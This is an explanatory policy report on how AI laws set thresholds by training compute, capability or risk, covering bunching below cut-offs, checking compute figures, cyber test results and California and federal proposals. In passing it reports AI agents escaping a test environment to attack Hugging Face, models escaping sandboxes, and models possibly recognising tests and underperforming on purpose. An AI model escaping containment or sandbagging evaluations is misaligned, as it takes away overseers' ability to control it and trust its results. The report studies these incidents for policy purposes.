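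The statement is strong evidence against treating 10^26 operations as the boundary of the frontier, but not against the broader claim that compute predicts capability. A company's largest model could still be its best, even if most of its models fall below the cut-off. The statement also doesn't establish how far below the cut-off any one model is. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would narrowly miss it, while a frontier model trained with 10^25 would mean that its developer had become far more efficient than was assumed when the cut-off was set.

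Distillation could also explain a low compute total, because a distilled model's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model. A regulator would need to know about the teacher before concluding that frontier capability now requires little compute.

Having a model fall below 10^26 FLOP affects Anthropic less than it would affect a company with no larger models, because a single model above that threshold triggers the company-wide duties. But the duty to publish a transparency report on release applies only to frontier models, so a model below the threshold doesn't need one.

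Anthropic also has a stake in this, since its proposed law would use a cut-off of 10^25. That is a reason to want exact totals from several developers before lowering the cut-off, but not to think the statement is false. The statement is about capability, and it doesn't establish whether models below 10^26 are dangerous enough to need the extra duties.

### From capability to harm

Access and safeguards can affect risk more than capability does. In the invented example below, attackers make 1,000 attempts with each of two models. The more capable model runs on the developer's servers, where safeguards block 99% of the attempts. Anyone can download the less capable model, and attackers have removed its safeguards.

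```
successful attacks = attempts × share not blocked × success rate

more capable, hosted:          1,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 4
less capable, downloadable:    1,000 × 1.00 × 0.10 = 100
```

The weaker model causes 25 times as many successful attacks. If someone stole the stronger model and removed its safeguards, 400 of the same 1,000 attempts would succeed. A regulator should therefore worry more about the weaker model if it expects safeguards to hold, but more about the stronger one if it fears theft. Training compute could identify the stronger model in advance, but it can't predict whether that model will be stolen and its safeguards removed.

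The International AI Safety Report similarly finds that test results alone cannot reliably predict risk, and that a given level of capability affects society differently depending on where people deploy a system, how they use it and how others respond. It also notes that for most risks there is little systematic data on how often AI causes harm or how serious the harm is. Researchers can measure how test scores change with compute, but they have too little reliable data to do the same for most kinds of harm as capability increases.

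A more capable model can even lower risk for a time if it improves defences. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software helps the software's owners as well as attackers, and total harm may fall if the owners use it first. Heim and Koessler accept that the number of malicious actors and society's ability to cope with attacks both affect where a compute threshold should be.

The right cut-off also depends on the type of harm. Hooker points out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can expose private information. These risks already increase with size far below 10^25 FLOP, so a law aimed at them would need a much lower cut-off or none. A cut-off of 10^26 FLOP makes sense only for harms that require something close to the best available model.

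### What recent incidents show about the 10^26 line

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, attribute the episode to a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards. The agents' capabilities made the attack possible, but better containment could have prevented it. Because OpenAI was running the agents internally, a threshold based on a model's number of users would not have identified the danger.

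California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An incident can fall outside the law either because the model used too little compute or because the event does not fit the definition of a critical safety incident, so the state's statement does not prove that the 10^26 FLOP threshold is too high. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody may therefore go unreported even if the model took 10^27 FLOP to train.

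Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047 instead. SB 1047 used the same compute cut-off and added a cost test, so it would not have covered any model that SB 53 excludes for using too little compute. Any advantage would have come from its heavier duties.

California's Government Operations Agency proposed stronger rules in its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 16 November 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers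 would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. They would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A wider definition of an incident would include harmless escapes and near misses, but only those involving models and developers that the law already covers. If an agent built on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP broke into a hospital's network, and its developer had never trained a larger model, the developer would still not have to report it unless the legislature also changed the law's scope. The governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company, and whether that developer had any duties would depend on which description the law followed.

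Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to extend beyond frontier models. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. This is direct evidence that a dangerous capability does not require access to a leading company's model, but it doesn't establish how much damage such worms will do, which depends on how many people release them and how well defenders respond. Matias and Zhang add that by early 2026, half of the AI agents people had downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

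California's legislature set SB 53's training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. In the bill's findings, as archived by AGORA, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass further legislation.

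## How do companies behave near a line, and who checks which side they are on?

A cut-off can change the quantity it is based on. Developers plan training runs in advance and know where the cut-off is, so some may choose to stay below it. Others may exceed it and report that they did not.

### What it costs to cross

A notch is a jump in total cost at a cut-off. Suppose a law's duties cost a developer $10 million a year if its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that each extra 10^24 FLOP of training adds $2 million to the developer's annual profit, up to the size it would choose without the law.

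```
gain from crossing = $2 million × (planned compute − 10^25) / 10^24

cross if   gain from crossing > $10 million
that is,   planned compute > 1.5 × 10^25
```

| Compute the developer would choose without the law (FLOP) | Gain from crossing | Gain minus cost of duties | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $2 million | −$8 million | Stop at 10^25 |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | $8 million | −$2 million | Stop at 10^25 |
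| 1.6 × 10^25 | $12 million | $2 million | Cross |
| 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $30 million | Cross |

Every developer that would have chosen between 1 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP stops at the line, which leaves that range empty. If the duties cost $20 million, the empty range would extend to 2 × 10^25. If they instead cost $1 million for each 10^24 FLOP above the line, all four developers would cross, because each increment would earn more than it cost.

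### How economists detect bunching

Bunching is a pile-up of companies just below a cut-off. Economists detect it by estimating how many companies of each size there would be without the law. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases. If a smooth curve predicts 100 companies with 49 employees and 96 with 50, but the records show 150 and 50 companies respectively, there are more companies than expected just below the cut-off and fewer just above it.

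An excess of companies just below a threshold could have causes other than the law, such as a preference for round numbers. Researchers therefore check whether the excess existed before the law and whether it also appears at numbers with no legal significance. The size of the excess also helps them estimate what the duties cost, because companies give up more growth to avoid more expensive duties.

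### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. Among other duties, a firm of that size must set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms' tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly those of about 200,000 manufacturers. They found that the number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. There were more firms than expected from about 46 to 49 employees, and fewer than expected just above the line.

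In their model, better managers run larger firms. The marginal manager earns the same profit by staying at 49 employees as by growing to n, the best size for a firm that has to pay for the duties:

```
a × f(49) − w × 49  =  a × f(n) − t × w × n − F

a = manager's ability            w = wage
f = output from a given staff    t = multiplier on labour costs
F = fixed cost of the duties
```

Managers with somewhat less ability keep their firms at 49 employees, while more able managers grow theirs past n. In one illustration, a 1% increase in labour costs and a small fixed cost put n at 60, so no firm has between 50 and 59 employees. From the French data, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour (t = 1.023). This estimate depends mainly on firms well above the line, which were smaller than they would otherwise have been. They put the total loss at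 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

These results use the employee counts that firms declared in their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculates the counts from payroll records, which are much harder for an employer to manipulate, and finds that the spike at 49 disappears.

They then compared the two figures for each firm from 2002 to 2015. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee line. The share that left out one employee jumped among firms with 50, the share that left out two jumped among firms with 51, and so on. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, in which each error brings the declared number to exactly 49.

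Firms had little to lose by under-reporting their number of employees, because the figure did not affect their taxes. It was also often the only public figure, so a union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. In practice, the declared number determined who complied. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% once that number passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had also checked payroll data and found a less distinct jump but similar costs. The staircase is still strong evidence that much of the bunching existed only on paper. Firms would not bother to misreport if the duties cost nothing, but the 3.4% estimate assumes that firms above the line comply. If many do not, the damage to growth is probably smaller.

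### Banks and moving thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further rules above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found an excess of banks just below both lines. There was no such excess before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no rules changed. They estimated that the rules cost a $50 billion bank as much as a 0.52% tax on its profits:

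```
$50 billion × 1.6% annual profit × 0.52% = $4.16 million a year
```

That would pay for about 52 compliance officers, but it is much less than most of the banks' own estimates. A legislature that relies on AI companies' estimates of their compliance costs may likewise set its cut-off too high.

From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion line with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares banks before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion eased, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion, where crossing the line mostly tightens requirements that already apply. Because the bunching moved with the lines, the rules are its most likely cause.

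The new lines did not stop banks from growing. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it. The Cleveland Fed could not test the $700 billion line because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covers AI models, and it is not known whether developers bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. As with the largest banks, the small number of models makes this hard to tell. Outsiders also have to estimate most models' compute, and the two standard methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. A cluster of models at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore appear to be spread between about 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25.

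McCandlish stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, but this is not evidence of bunching, since the models may be far below the line or smaller for commercial reasons. The EU's guide figure of 10^23 FLOP would provide more data, since hundreds of models are above it, but its duties are lighter, so developers have less reason to avoid them.

AI developers also have an incentive to stay below a threshold, but its strength depends on what they give up by stopping there. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades. But if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a developer's planned run grows from 1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half months. Stopping at the line in the invented example would therefore make sense only briefly, because a developer that stayed there would fall behind its rivals.

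On the other hand, a developer can aim for a number more precisely than most employers can, because a training run is a single planned project with a compute budget, while staff join and leave throughout the year. Any bunching among AI models could therefore be very close to the line. The decisions of two or three developers could also matter more than those of hundreds of French manufacturers.

The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on what the law classifies. The EU classifies models, so a developer has a reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP with each new one. In the three American states, a developer that already has a model above 10^26 FLOP gains less by keeping its next model below that threshold, because it avoids only model-specific duties such as the transparency report. The $500 million revenue cut-off creates a similar incentive, but a company would have to turn away sales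 to stay below it.

Bunching is not always bad for safety. A developer that trains a less capable model to avoid the duties may also have made a less dangerous one. If the developer lowers only the figure it reports, as many French firms do, the danger is unchanged and the regulator does not know about it.

### When companies decide for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must post the audit online and notify applicants of the tool's use.

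For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 95% may have complied with the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how much weight each one gives the output.

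An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was not covered by the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might be illegally withholding an unfavourable audit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

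The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the 5% figure may not hold for other employers. But a larger sample would not resolve the ambiguity. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024, but nobody knows how many there should have been. Bommasani and colleagues see widespread non-compliance in New York, but the student survey supports only the narrower conclusion that the public cannot measure non-compliance.

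Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits, because an audit that showed a tool selecting one group much less often than another could help someone sue for discrimination. In American employment practice, a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's is a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city's enforcement agency had to rely on complaints, but applicants seldom knew enough to make one.

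A count of operations leaves much less room for interpretation than a phrase like "substantially assist". But when a developer files no report, a regulator may not know whether it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP or with 3 × 10^26. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to file an estimate once they pass half the cut-off. A company near the cut-off would then have to commit to a figure that a regulator could later prove false.

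### Who can check a compute figure?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that policies in the EU, the United States and the UK relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify them. A developer that considers only money will report honestly if:

```
probability of detection × penalty > cost of the duties
```

Suppose again that the duties cost $10 million a year. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $2 billion in turnover is $60 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed one in six for the expected fine to outweigh the savings from not complying. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be too low even if detection were certain, although repeat violations and reputational damage would add to the company's losses.

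Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Six of them are the most directly relevant to checking a reported figure.

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Omits computing done elsewhere | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site is doing large, sustained computation | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now for rough detection |
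| Workload classification | Whether chips are training AI | Accuracy under deliberate evasion is unknown | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a data centre has and how it is used | Takes a lot of labour and is not continuous | Usable now |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | No working prototype | Needs research and development |
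| Proof of training | Whether the stated process produced the model | No secure and efficient method yet | Needs research and development |

Cloud providers' billing records can settle clear cases but not close ones. Suppose they show that a developer used 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 20 days. The total number of operations depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieved, which is usually between 20% and 60%.

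```
maximum at peak speed:  16,000 × 20 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25
at 20% utilisation:                                    5.5 × 10^24
at 60% utilisation:                                    1.7 × 10^25
```

The developer could be on either side of the 10^25 line. If it had used twice as many chips for twice as long, it would be above the line even at 20% utilization. Bunching near the line therefore makes verification harder, because billing records are inconclusive for more models. Data on how busy the chips were would narrow the range of compute the developer could have used.

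Auditors can also compare these records with the developer's own training logs. But Illinois will require annual audits only of large frontier developers. A company that wrongly classifies itself as below the line would not hire an auditor, so a regulator would need another way to find it.

Meters built into chips could eventually reduce the need to trust the developer. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough for regulators to rely on. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, that would not happen until between late 2031 and 2034.

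Proof of training would let a verifier check the training process. The developer would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals and record the data used between them. The verifier could then repeat a few segments of the training and see whether the results matched the saved copies.

According to Ansari, either technology can deter commercial developers, even if it can be defeated, as long as cheating costs more than complying. If complying costs $10 million, a meter that costs $20 million to defeat would remove the financial reason to cheat.

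## Can the line be drawn on capability or on risk itself?

Even a verified compute figure shows only how much calculation went into a model. Regulators could instead base a threshold on what the finished model can do, or on how much harm it is likely to cause. These measures are more directly related to the danger than compute is, but they are harder to obtain.

### How a capability threshold works

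To set a capability threshold, a company or regulator names a harmful task, chooses tests that show whether a model can do it, sets a passing level, and decides which safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. AI companies wrote most of the existing thresholds of this kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, cites a count by the research organisation METR, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies.

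Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level of cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". This definition describes a task but doesn't specify a test or a passing level. One possible test is a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected the results of six models on this test, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, except GPT-4o, whose average comes from runs with 10 million.

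| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished three times as many attacks. A threshold of five full attacks would therefore separate them, but a threshold of 20 steps would not.

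OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards when it released the model. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no requirement, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum to prevent such differences. All models would be tested with the same token budget and software, and a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of full attacks was distinguishable from zero. They chose zero because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because a line between none and some is easier to defend than a particular percentage.

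The rule is also meant to keep a single lucky run from putting a model over the line, so it uses a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the results. A model crosses the line if the bottom of this range is above zero. But with the type of interval chosen, the bottom is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts puts it at about 0.25%, and two successes put it at 2.5%. Requiring the bottom to be at least 1% would fix this, because a model would then need two successes in ten attempts.

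### Why test results can mislead

A model can fail a test by chance. One that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so ten failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. On the simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of a plateau. Fixing the budget makes companies' results comparable, but a model that fails with 100 million tokens may still succeed for an attacker who uses a billion.

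A capability score also depends on the tools and the tasks selected. GPT-5.5 solved 81.8% of a subset of CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, using OpenAI's own test software. The best published result on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%. The tasks and models differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the software, but it shows that a CyberGym score means little without a description of the test.

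Some models recognise tests and may then perform below their ability. Anthropic measured in trials how much its models help people with biological protocols. The improvement factor was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at the task, or it may have recognised the trial and performed below its ability. The trials were also small and had no confidence intervals, so the differences between the models could be noise.

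Other tests become too easy. The best models score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. When scores are this close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI has acknowledged the same problem with a set of written questions about biological threats.

High scores can also exaggerate danger. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, but answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. In a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND, people using a language model did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than people using only the internet. RAND tested much older models, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows why a test score alone cannot establish how much a model helps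 an attacker.

Because of these errors, companies sometimes treat a threshold as crossed when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI did this for biology with GPT-5, although it said it lacked definitive evidence. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model, but it also makes the result depend more on the company's judgement. Anthropic has said that "many models already" meet its threshold for helping experts to make novel weapons if the threshold is read literally. It does not apply the literal reading because it thinks the wording fails to capture the risk it is concerned about.

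A regulator would need firmer definitions than these. OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), policymakers would still have to create much of what the proposed system needs, including its threshold definitions and the institutions that assess models.

### What a risk threshold requires

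Regulators in other industries have for decades used risk thresholds, which are limits on the estimated probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

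A risk limit means little until the regulator specifies which harms it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to set three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit looks three times as lenient but is almost the same, because the old ones added up to 90.

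For AI, the regulator must also choose a baseline. Criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed, so the relevant quantity is usually the harm a model adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if a company may include in the baseline the harm its competitors' models would cause anyway, each company can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. Risks that fall within the limit for each model can also add up. If 20 models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 500.

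Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung see several advantages in risk thresholds. A limit on expected deaths or dollars of damage can apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds might allow very different amounts of harm. The developer can choose the cheapest safeguards that keep risk below the limit. If the developer has to accept a limit before seeing the risk estimate, it also cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

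Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the information needed is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators can't copy a limit from elsewhere either, because the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries.

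### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, then works out which capabilities would push risk above it without extra safeguards. Those capabilities become the threshold for everyday decisions. Risk estimates should "inform" these decisions but not determine them. For example, a high estimate might lead to further tests or a report to the regulator without automatically preventing a release.

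Suppose a regulator will accept one AI-assisted blackout every 100 years and expects 20 attempts a year.

```
acceptable success rate per attempt
    = 0.01 blackouts a year / 20 attempts a year
    = 0.05%
```

The regulator then has to decide which test score corresponds to a 0.05% success rate against a real power company. Although the risk threshold is exact, the capability threshold is only as accurate as this conversion. If attacks succeed a hundredth as often in reality as in the test, the capability threshold should be a score of 5%. If they succeed a tenth as often, it should be 0.5%.

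In a later paper, Anterola and colleagues try out the method on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the results support only part of the recommendation.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each type, they multiply the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible by the success rate and the harm per success. They then add up the results. Their calculation for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies shows how a test score enters the model:

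```
extra attempts   = 10% of 50,000 a year   = 5,000
success rate     = 6 of 10 on the simulated network = 0.60
harm per success = $4 million

harm added by AI = 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million
                 = $12 billion a year
```

This assumes that a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would succeed as often against real companies as on the simulated network. The paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack. That gives 8.4%, which would put the added harm at about $1.7 billion.

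The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. The researchers assumed most of the inputs, choosing them to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The table shows the added harm at each of these baselines, depending on who has access.

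| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
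| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. At the central baseline, safeguards would have to reduce harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring damage below that figure. The comparison is loose, because SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes. The estimate also leaves out AI's benefits for defence. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, about $18 billion in damage would remain.

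The near-zero figure for internal use deserves particular caution because it covers misuse by staff and theft of the model, but not a model that attacks outsiders on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI.

The calculation does not justify setting the capability threshold at the first full attack. A model that never completes one would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because it could help with simpler crimes. A regulator who strictly applied a $1 billion limit would therefore have to act long before a model reached the proposed threshold. Anterola and colleagues say that their threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. In this case, the risk estimate gives a reason to care about cyber capability and access, but it does not determine the threshold.

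### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues could not propose a usable limit for biological weapons. The formula is the same, but they found no data for any of its terms. Successful sophisticated attacks are too rare to provide a modern base rate, nobody has observed how often attackers complete the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but unlike with cybercrime, they cannot check their estimates against past attacks.

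The available tests are also incomplete. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models have not saturated, that several companies have validated, and that covers the whole process from planning to release, but found none. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while the hardest steps involve obtaining materials and doing physical work.

As with cyberattacks, a single almost impossible step can hold an attacker back, even if AI helps a lot with the others. But there may be several ways around a step that looks like a bottleneck. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 27% chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation could also make the physical steps easier, so they may not remain an obstacle.

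The paper therefore describes a limit that experts could set later. It would apply when a simulation based on their estimates showed, with high confidence, that AI had greatly improved an attacker's chances at the hardest steps. Until then, a company cannot treat the lack of a numerical limit as evidence that a model is safe. Both halves of the paper support the warning by Koessler and colleagues against basing decisions directly on risk estimates, but they give less support to the idea that current estimates can be used to set capability thresholds.

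### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl make a more ambitious proposal in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026). They want developers to prove statistically that a system fails no more often than society accepts. A public authority would first set the maximum failure probability and define the inputs for which it applies. The developer would then test whether the system meets that limit.

To test an emergency braking system, for example, the tester takes images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies of each, with glare or scratches on the lens. For every copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be converted to one, a standard formula gives the probability that the system will choose a wrong answer. The tester averages this probability over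 many images and adds a margin for sampling error. This guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that the true failure rate is below the limit.

The method works without access to the system's internals. In an experiment with small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer. But the guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks, and it holds only if the scores are normally distributed, the sample is representative and real inputs stay within the tested range.

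The required sample can also be impossibly large. Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion for the braking system, and they calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. For 99% confidence, it gives:

```
sample size = ln(100) / (2 × margin^2)

margin of 1 in 100:        about 23,000 images
margin of 1 in a billion:  about 2.3 × 10^18 images
```

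At one million images per second, the larger sample would take more than 70,000 years. The method could certify a modest failure rate, but this version could not certify the rate in the example.

Language models fit the assumptions poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. The estimates were still accurate in the cases they could check, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. A general-purpose model also has no fixed range of inputs, and someone trying to misuse it will look for inputs that make it fail. The proposal is therefore better suited to assessing a braking system than to assessing the catastrophic risks in frontier AI laws. Its first stage could still be useful for those laws, because it requires a public authority to state how much risk is acceptable before a company reports its results.

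### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American laws on frontier AI already set numerical thresholds for severity. Under SB 53, large developers must assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A draft federal bill by Anthropic uses the same numbers for a different purpose. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report of 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on this scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to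 suspend the model.

SB 53 uses the numbers to define which disasters a company must plan for, while the draft uses the same numbers to limit when the government may intervene. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which is a stricter condition than in Anthropic's June framework, where catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material."

Critics think the limit is too high. Mother Jones objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud would not count. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that any reasonable person would want the attack on Hugging Face reported, but that it would not have triggered anything.

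Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the numbers came directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also said the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to be reported, even if it did not justify blocking the model.

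Cimino's reply is less convincing on the government's other powers. He says the limit would not restrict them, but according to CNA, the draft prohibits every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

One argument for making a model hard to block is that a president could abuse emergency powers against an AI company he disliked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes this risk, though he considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The risk is a reason for a court to review the decision, but it is not a reason to set the minimum at 50 casualties instead of five.

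### Why a harm limit needs a forecast

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths by early November 2026. Officials can count the damage and deaths only after an incident, so the government would have to rely on a forecast to use the power in time to prevent one.

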